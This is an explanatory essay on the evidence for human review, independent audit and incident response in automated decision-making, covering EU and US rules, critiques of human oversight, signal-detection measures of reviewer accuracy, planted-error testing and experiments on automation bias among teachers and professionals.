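# Do Human Review, Independent Audit and Incident Response Work in Automated Decision-Making? The Evidence

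## The three safeguards and what the law requires of them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, recommend or rank decisions about people, with or without human approval. Welfare agencies use it to check eligibility and find overpayments, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, employers to sort job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, and online platforms to remove posts. Some software learns patterns from past data, and some only applies rules that officials wrote. Laws on automated decision-making rely on three safeguards: human review, independent audit and incident response.

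Take a woman who receives housing benefit and works irregular shifts. Software at the benefits agency compares the income she declared with the income her employers reported, finds the employers' figure higher, and proposes to stop her payments and reclaim a year's money. In fact one employer filed the same month's pay twice. (Conflicting income records are also an example in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, of a case that software ought to hand to a person.)

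In human review, a person with the power to change a single automated output examines it, before or after it takes effect. Here, a caseworker could open the file before the payments stop, see the duplicate and reject the proposal. If the payments have already stopped, an official could see the duplicate on appeal and reverse the decision.

An independent audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and is done by someone who neither built the system nor runs it. Here, an auditor from outside both the agency and its software supplier would pull several hundred such proposals, count how many rest on duplicate filings, check whether the mistakes fall mostly on shift workers, and find out what the caseworkers did with the proposals, but would not decide her case.

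Incident response covers everything people do after a harm or a near miss. Here it starts when someone at the agency notices that a dozen complaints describe the same error. Staff then have to report the error upwards, switch off the income check, trace everyone else it affected and pay them back. A caseworker who sees one file at a time is badly placed to notice the pattern, and an auditor is better placed but may arrive a year later.

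### On paper and in practice

Auditors ask two questions about any safeguard. The first, design effectiveness, is whether it would achieve its aim if people carried it out as written. The second, operating effectiveness, is whether people carried it out consistently over a period. The distinction comes from the audit of company accounts, and the assurance reports that software firms give their customers also use it. A "Type 1" report covers the design of a firm's controls on a given date, and a "Type 2" report also covers how they operated over a period of months.

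Suppose the agency's manual requires caseworkers to open the payslips and write down a reason before they confirm any proposal to stop payments. An auditor who reads the manual will find little wrong with it. An auditor who checks the computer logs may find that one caseworker confirmed 200 proposals in an afternoon without opening any payslips. The review step exists, but the woman still loses her money. Review can also fail when caseworkers follow the manual and look carefully at every case, because they can't catch the error if their screen shows the software's conclusion and leaves out the payslips.

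*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for a well-designed review. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome ("causal power"), know enough about the case and the system to see when to do so ("epistemic access"), be in a state to pay attention and act ("self-control"), and want to prevent the harm ("fitting intentions"). These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not experiment, but they make a useful checklist. The reviewer whose screen omits the payslips lacks epistemic access, and one with 200 cases an afternoon probably fails the condition of self-control. The EDPS adds that reviewers with full formal authority may still hold back from overruling the system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right, a problem that a manual will not reveal.

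A caseworker can also read the payslips and still accept the software's conclusion because software produced it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking that the case calls for. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a caseworker misses an underpayment that the software did not flag. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice against contrary evidence, as when a caseworker stops the payments even though the duplicate payslip is in plain view. Logs are of limited help in detecting this bias because the review did take place. Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that training helps somewhat but does not eliminate the bias.

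### Seven provisions

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems and reports of serious incidents, and the Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest online platforms. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs US federal agencies' use of AI. California's SB 53 covers safety incidents at the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

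| Rule | Who must do what | Applies from | Proof that the safeguard works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations may not take significant decisions about people solely by automated means, with exceptions; where a contract or consent is the exception, people can demand human intervention and contest the result | May 2018 | None required; regulators expect more than a token human |
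| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee, override and stop them | 2 December 2027 (benefits, hiring and similar uses); 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) | No explicit test of how many errors overseers catch |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days | Formally 2 August 2026; in substance, with the high-risk rules | None required |
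| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year | 2023 for the first platforms | In part: the auditor gives an opinion on compliance |
| Local Law 144 | Employers must obtain an independent bias audit of a hiring tool no more than a year before using it, publish a summary and notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 | Published figures, but no pass mark |
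| M-25-21 | Federal agencies must test, assess and monitor high-impact AI, train its operators and offer human review and appeal | Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document this | For the software, in part; for the reviewers, no test of whether they catch errors |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2026 | None required |

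### When a score is a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, so an organisation that puts a person somewhere in the process can argue that the article doesn't apply. Green points out that this rewards organisations for adding a rubber stamp. Data protection authorities saw the problem early. European guidance on the GDPR requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator considers that a rubber-stamped decision still falls under the article.

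The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached that assessment but received only an outline. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

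Article 22 applies on three conditions, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023): there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The main question was whether a score that one company sends to another counts as a decision. Nobody disputed that software produced the score, or that granting or refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that the score is a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with the person. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of article 22*, a law firm's summary, reports that after a poor score the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that if only the bank had made a decision, OQ could have demanded the logic behind the score from the bank, which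 did not have it, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

Bristows' note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. This matters to people who never learn that software has scored them.

The CJEU did not quantify "strongly", and it left the German court to decide whether one of the exceptions covered SCHUFA. Still, the ruling focuses on how much a person influenced the decision rather than whether they took part. The same reasoning suggests that if caseworkers at the benefits agency confirm practically every proposal, the proposal is the decision, though this is an inference because the case involved two separate companies rather than one office. The EDPS offers no legal interpretation, but its practical advice is similar. It says that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations,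 the organisation should treat the system as though it ran on its own.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific than the GDPR about what a reviewer needs. A high-risk system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. The article also names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that supplies the system. It concerns what the design makes possible, so in auditing terms it is a rule about design effectiveness. The deployer, here the benefits agency, is largely responsible for operation, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

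These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules will apply to systems for deciding on benefits, hiring or school admission from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that installs its software before December 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to make staff competent in AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but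 they need not guarantee "any specific level" of it.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is ten days where a death may be involved and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. To report in time, a provider may file an incomplete report and add to it later. In sectors that have their own reporting rules, only violations of fundamental rights must be reported under Article 73. Because all these time limits depend on someone becoming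 aware of the incident, they never start if an agency doesn't connect its dozen complaints.

Article 73, which covers incident reporting, applies from 2 August 2026 but will probably have little effect before December 2027. The adopted text of the Omnibus postpones only three sections of another chapter, so Article 73 keeps the general start date. However, the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed duties, but it was writing when negotiators reached the provisional deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission put draft guidance for providers out for consultation in September 2025 and had still not issued a final version by late July 2026.

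### Audits and American rules

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act and Local Law 144 both require an outside auditor, but for very different jobs. Under Article 37, the auditor gives an opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative) on whether the platform met its obligations under the act, and must explain any part on which it could not reach a conclusion. Under Local Law 144, the auditor of a hiring tool has the much smaller task of calculating impact ratios. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so if a tool passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure and sends the required notices, though it may well be liable under ordinary discrimination law.

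The federal memorandum M-25-21 covers more systems than Article 22. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a caseworker, as an organisation might hope to do under Article 22. The agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor for problems afterwards and, "when appropriate", give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. It must stop using any system that does not comply.

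The exemptions are considerable. Small pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements after finding that they would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The independent reviewer of the impact assessment works inside the agency and need only have taken no part in developing the system, so the review is not an independent audit in the sense used above. The memorandum also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. If the income check in the example only compares two numbers, M-25-21 would not apply to it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind.

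It mostly requires evidence about the AI system itself. Agencies must provide "training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate high-impact AI, which is the closest anything in the table comes to a check on reviewers. But it does not require agencies to find out how often those people notice a wrong output.

SB 53 barely covers decisions about individuals. Its critical safety incidents are events such as deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. An agency that wrongly stopped ten thousand people's benefits would not have to report the error under SB 53.

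### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that call for human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for oversight that is "meaningful". Green found that the drafters invoked rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protects either. When they mentioned research on how people work with algorithms, they usually did so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

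Green first objects that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most research suggests they cannot. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss the many contested systems where a human already signs off, and a right to review after the fact leaves it to people who have already been harmed to seek a correction. Giving officials discretion to override the software does not help if they override it in the wrong cases. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" oversight. Green identifies three components of it in them (power to disagree, understanding of the algorithm, and attention to all the relevant information) and argues that each either fails to improve decisions or is extremely hard to achieve. Agencies also buy software because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, a structural problem described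 in older work on industrial automation.

The second charge is that putting a human in the process makes it easier to adopt a doubtful system and gives its owners someone to blame afterwards. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". Green answers that the chief and the vendors had chosen the technology, which by the chief's own admission was wrong 96 percent of the time. Courts also rely on human discretion to justify using such systems. In *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use scores if they may not change any sentence, since they can improve sentencing only by changing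 some.

Green would keep the humans but shift the burden of proof to the agency, requiring more of it than any rule in the table does. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to write a report justifying the algorithm's use in the decision at all and showing evidence that the planned oversight works. That evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use the system. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring after launch, for instance by tracking overrides (decisions that depart from the software's output) for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required its city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

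Green's best-supported claim is that policymakers had not tested their assumption. Green also makes the stronger claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. That claim rests on research published up to 2021, and Green's own paper reports exceptions, including an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues read much of the same literature and call the results mixed.

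### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some reasons for human review, such as dignity, would hold even if reviewers made no fewer mistakes than the software. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Green also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. An algorithm treats the woman with the duplicate payslip as one of many people whose figures do not match. On this view, the agency owes her a judgement about her own circumstances. This does not mean that everyone should be able to insist on a human for every decision, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Green also cites, doubts that a general right to this would be wise.

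Giving people a way to contest decisions is a separate reason for human review. The law professor Danielle Citron warned in 2008 that automated systems threaten due process, because people often get no notice of a decision and no real opportunity to inspect or challenge it. A person who can show her payslips to an official with the power to act has had a hearing, however often the official makes mistakes. She may also bring facts that the software never had, and weighing those is a different task from checking a score.

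Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a reviewer morally responsible for the outcome, so a reviewer who has all three can be held to account. A reviewer who lacks the power or the knowledge is instead a scapegoat, as in Green's Detroit example.

None of these arguments justifies the work of the caseworker who confirmed 200 files in an afternoon without opening them. Nobody received an individual judgement or a hearing, and the caseworker knew too little about any of the cases to answer for them. An agency that defends human review on grounds of dignity does not have to prove that its reviewers outperform the software, but it still has to show that they read the files and were free to disagree. Legislators have seldom relied on dignity alone. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it called human oversight, along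 with other measures, "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety", which is a testable claim about preventing harm.

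## How to measure whether a safeguard works

To test whether a safeguard prevents harm, an evaluator has to choose what to count. For human review, the possible measures provide evidence that ranges from very weak to strong.

The weakest evidence that a safeguard works is that a policy exists, such as a manual that tells caseworkers to open the payslips. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a checklist for the AI Act that might include whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had training, and whether there is a stop button. An agency could tick every box without any caseworker ever having caught an error. It could instead watch overseers at work and count the bad outputs they catch, but that costs far more, and the agency might have to do it again whenever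 the software or the staff change.

A log of each step is better, because an auditor can use it to find a caseworker who confirmed 200 decisions in an afternoon. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether someone who kept a payslip on screen for five minutes was reading it.

Changed outputs are even better evidence, since they show that reviewers can and sometimes do disagree with the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, suggests comparing the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, with the software's measured error rate. If the software makes mistakes and a reviewer never overrides it, the required review is not taking place.

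An override can itself be a mistake, so evidence that reviewers changed the wrong outputs and left the right ones alone is stronger than a count of overrides. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, recommends counting four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else.

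The strongest evidence that a review works is that people ended up better off than they would have been without it. A review may catch an error too late to prevent harm, as when a caseworker spots a duplicate payslip three months after a woman fell behind with her rent. Reviewing every file carefully may also delay everyone's payments. Measuring the effect means comparing people whose cases were reviewed with similar people whose cases were not. This is difficult because agencies often learn what happened to only some of the people they decide about, and seldom assign cases to reviewers at random.

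Agencies rarely measure the accuracy of overrides or their effect on people's lives, and official guidance seldom tells them how. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight but largely leave organisations to choose their own measures and pass marks. One UK framework gives an example threshold, under which reviewers must find more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. This tests the software and assumes that the reviewers' judgement is sound.

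### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the agency's software proposes stopping payments in 1,000 cases, and 100 of those proposals are wrong. Two caseworkers, A and B, each review all 1,000 and override 50. An override corrects an error if the proposal was wrong and creates one if it was right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
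| Right proposals overridden | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Errors left after review | 60 + 10 = 70 | 95 + 45 = 140 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | about 2.0 | 0 |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review reduces errors. Two review processes, A and B, could have the same override rate but opposite effects. If there would have been 100 errors without review, A could remove 30 of them while B adds 40 more.

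The last three rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make decisions on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they override.

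The theory assumes that every file arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong outputs look less suspicious than some right ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, d' is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It is calculated as d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For A, z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.011) is about −2.29, so d' is about 2.0. B's two rates are equal, so d' is 0, which means B did no better than someone picking 50 files at random.

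The theory also describes how suspicious a reviewer has to be before overriding, which psychologists call the criterion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One gets 84 percent right and the other 74 percent, yet both have a d' of 2.0. The lower scorer is too ready to answer "yes", and does so for nearly every old face but also for half of the new ones.

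The same thing can happen at the agency. Imagine a caseworker C, who is as good as A at telling wrong proposals from right ones but overrides on much weaker suspicion. C catches 84 of the 100 wrong proposals and also overrides 144 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 160 errors, more than under B, but only 16 people wrongly lose their benefits, compared with 60 under A and 95 under B. If wrongly stopping someone's money is more than about three times as bad as wrongly letting a payment continue, C is the best reviewer. The agency could also ask C to override only on stronger suspicion, whereas no change of threshold would help B.

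An evaluation that reports only accuracy, or only how often reviewers agree with the software, misses changes in how reviewers weigh evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two ways of presenting an AI system's advice can produce the same accuracy while changing how much evidence reviewers demand. Reviewers' expertise in the subject did not protect them from this effect.

These calculations also assume that someone knows which 100 proposals were wrong. A phone call to the employer can confirm that a payslip is a duplicate, but it is harder to say whether a hiring tool was wrong to reject an applicant. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a supplier that defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and ask whether an employer's overseer would have to follow that definition. If the standard is unsettled, it is also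 unclear whether an overseer who accepted the tool's output showed automation bias. A hit rate for such decisions can't be interpreted without knowing which standard the evaluators chose.

### Planting known errors

In live work, nobody has a full list of the wrong outputs, so testers can plant known errors among the ordinary files to see whether reviewers catch them.

Airport baggage screening has long used this idea. After the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990 required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve human performance at checkpoints, the agency began developing threat image projection. This software inserts a picture of a bomb or gun into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, planned a trial at Los Angeles International Airport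 to compare screeners who trained with such images against a control group. The trial concentrated on home-made bombs, which screeners found less reliably than guns. The FAA wanted both to monitor screeners and to keep them alert, since screeners who never see a bomb may stop expecting one.

Later research supports that worry. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. In each comparison, the target was present about half the time in one condition and at most 30 percent of the time in the other. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell whether a target was present (d') did not reliably change. The increase in evidence demanded was largest in small studies, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

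People can be much worse at spotting rare targets than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If caseworkers behave the same way, each software improvement that makes errors rarer will also make caseworkers more likely to miss the errors that remain. This is an extrapolation, because reading a benefits file differs from searching a picture.

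Planted errors also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays. When people had to look for both T and O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. An agency that plants duplicate payslips may therefore make its staff better at finding duplicates but no better at noticing a misread medical certificate. It will also overestimate how many errors they catch when nobody is planting any. Planting errors is not always the best way to improve detection, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not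 improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34 percent to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88 percent of planted images on average, but they may have caught some of them only because the images looked fake.

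A high hit rate proves little if the testers ignore false alarms. A screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted gun. A fair test of caseworkers therefore mixes files containing planted errors with files the testers know are correct, and counts both the errors caught and the correct files wrongly flagged.

Someone also has to run the test properly. The US transport department's inspector general found in the *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) that the FAA had introduced planted images without controls on the use of restricted passwords or enough guidance on settings. *Aviation Security*, a later report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), charted the percentage of airports that had not reported their planted-image data for fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

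Even if a caseworker catches all 30 planted errors, the test cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 10 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A caseworker with a true miss rate of 9.5 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.905^30) of catching all 30. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula Lonkar applies to errors in document-reading software. Lowering the limit to 5 percent takes 59 planted errors without a miss, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. If testers plant one error in every 50 files, a caseworker would have to review nearly 15,000 files to encounter 299 of them.

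The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and using the same duplicate payslip 30 times is closer to running one test than 30. An agency can pool results from all its caseworkers to get a more precise estimate for the office, but the average may hide one caseworker who misses nearly every error.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

Reviewers cannot correct outputs they never see. Many organisations send only uncertain or sensitive cases to a person and let the rest take effect without review. If 20 of 100 wrong proposals reach a caseworker who catches 90 percent of them, the caseworker corrects 18 and the other 82 take effect. A test that planted errors among that caseworker's cases would still produce an excellent score, because it would cover only the cases sent for review.

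Small technical choices can change how many cases reach a person. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. Each set-up matched human coders 68 to 70 percent of the time. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to all eight, sending an output to a human if the model's score fell below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of outputs, depending on the set-up.

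With the default set-up, the rule helped somewhat. It flagged 36 percent of the outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 percent, compared with 69.6 percent overall. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule flagged almost nothing, and accuracy among the unflagged outputs was practically the same as before. Yorke cautions that the score in this set-up may come from a point in the text before the final answer. No human reviewed the flagged outputs, so the experiment covers only which outputs would have reached a reviewer.

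An agency could instead run several versions of a model and review the cases on which they disagree. This would miss any errors that the versions share. On 191 of Yorke's questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but an agency using this method would not have reviewed any of them.

Reviewing everything is not always right either. Lonkar derives that review is worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the output is right, r is the probability that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. In the example above, q is 0.90. A's review leaves errors in 7 percent of files, so it is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 3 percent of the loss from an error. B's review leaves errors in 14 percent of files, so it would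 not be worthwhile even if it were free. Because the rule depends on the loss from an error, it makes little sense to use a single confidence threshold for every kind of case. A decision that takes away someone's whole income deserves review even at a level of confidence high enough to let a small adjustment go unreviewed.

### Measuring audits

Four measures are more informative than the number of audits an agency has commissioned or whether it has a review policy. A good result on one of the four does not make up for a bad result on another.

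Coverage is the share of systems in use, and of the decisions they make, that auditors have examined. An agency needs a complete list of its systems to calculate coverage. An audit of the income check may still leave out the caseworkers who confirm its proposals, or the month in which many employers file twice.

Whether an audit can find a problem depends on the quality of its method. An auditor who checks 299 random proposals and finds no error can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 1 percent are wrong. In a system that issues 100,000 proposals a year, that could still mean errors affecting nearly 1,000 people. Excluding questions can also raise measured accuracy without improving the system. When Yorke dropped every question on which the eight set-ups disagreed, the default set-up's measured accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no answers had changed.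 An agency could test its auditors directly by giving them a copy of the system with known faults, but such tests are rare.

Independence usually means that the auditor has no financial or managerial ties to the company that built the system. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough if the auditor and the company rely on the same AI model or on similar training data, because they may then share blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring independence by dividing the auditor's miss rate on the company's own faults by its miss rate on faults planted by someone else. If an auditor misses 40 percent of the company's faults but only 20 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the auditor shares some of the company's blind spots. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The proposal is theoretical, and the related measurements that Ghanem cites concern AI-written programs and AI models that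 judge other models. Auditors of automated decisions rarely make such measurements and generally just declare their independence.

Correction is the share of findings that the audited organisation has fixed. Organisations often track this themselves, marking a finding as closed once they have taken some action. A stronger measure is for someone outside the organisation to repeat the original test, but this happens much less often. If an organisation marks 18 of 20 findings as closed and a retest shows that 9 of those 18 faults still occur, the audit has led to 9 corrections.

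### Measuring incident response

A low number of reported incidents can mean that little goes wrong or that nobody is looking. The share of all incidents that the organisation detected is more useful, but it is rarely measured because that requires estimating how many incidents the organisation missed. One way to estimate this is to search for harm independently. Suppose an auditor draws a random sample of files and finds 20 people whose payments the agency wrongly stopped, only 5 of whom appear in the agency's incident log. The best estimate is that the agency detects a quarter of such cases, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

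Time to stop runs from the first harm until the faulty process stops. Organisations find it easier to start counting when they became aware of the problem, as Article 73 of the AI Act does for its reporting deadlines. If the income check starts in January to count payslips twice, staff connect the complaints in June and someone switches the check off in July, the agency can report that it acted within a month, although people lost money for six. Ghanem recommends halt drills that record how long it takes to stop a system. Agencies can also walk a case through the reporting rules to see whether anyone would have had to report it. Neither exercise shows how long staff would take to notice a real fault.

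Recurrence is the return of the same kind of failure after the organisation has declared it fixed. The measured rate depends on how broadly staff define "the same kind". If they record a fault in January as "duplicate filing by employer X", a duplicate filing by employer Y the following year counts as a new incident and the recurrence rate stays at zero. Agencies also seldom follow up for long enough to see whether a failure recurs.

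Redress is the share of harmed people whom the organisation has traced and fully compensated, and how long this took. An organisation's own figures tend to cover only those who complained. If an agency's faulty check made 500 people pay money they didn't owe, 60 complained and the agency repaid all 60, it has settled every complaint but compensated only 12 percent of the people it harmed. It has to search its own records to find the other 440, some of whom may still believe they owed the money.

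## Laboratory and survey experiments on human reviewers

In an experiment, as in a test with planted errors, researchers know which outputs are wrong. They can also vary one feature of the task at random and measure the effect.

### One wrong mark, two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 working teachers in Greece one piece of marked schoolwork to check. The work had five answers, and the teacher also received a list showing which were correct. The mark was always 5 out of 10, which was 3 points away from the fair mark. The pupil either had four answers right and deserved 8 (the harsh version) or had one right and deserved 2 (the lenient version). The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought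 the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, regions and backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The paper's headline figure, a 22 percent larger gap under the AI label, is based on this adjusted estimate. The raw averages differ by about 14 percent.

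When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair mark when the lenient mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as the AI's. Under both labels, they were further from the fair mark than in the harsh version. The estimate of the label's effect is imprecise and alone can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the effect differed between the two versions.

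The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or rated themselves as good with technology. The confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap with those of their comparison groups, so the evidence is weaker than Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* suggests when it reports that the most capable users defer most.

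The reason for the effect is also unsettled. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' views of how able and responsible the AI was. But they asked about these views only after the teachers had entered their marks, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions.

The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting correct answers, so lack of information can't explain their errors. Some may have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve an 8, but the result held when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point in either direction. The experiment used one exercise per teacher and one size of error, and no pupil's grade depended on the outcome.

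### Professionals who knew the AI might discriminate

Recruiters and lenders have no list of correct answers. They also have to watch for discrimination, which is hard to see in a single case because it is a pattern across many decisions.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done five minutes of sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

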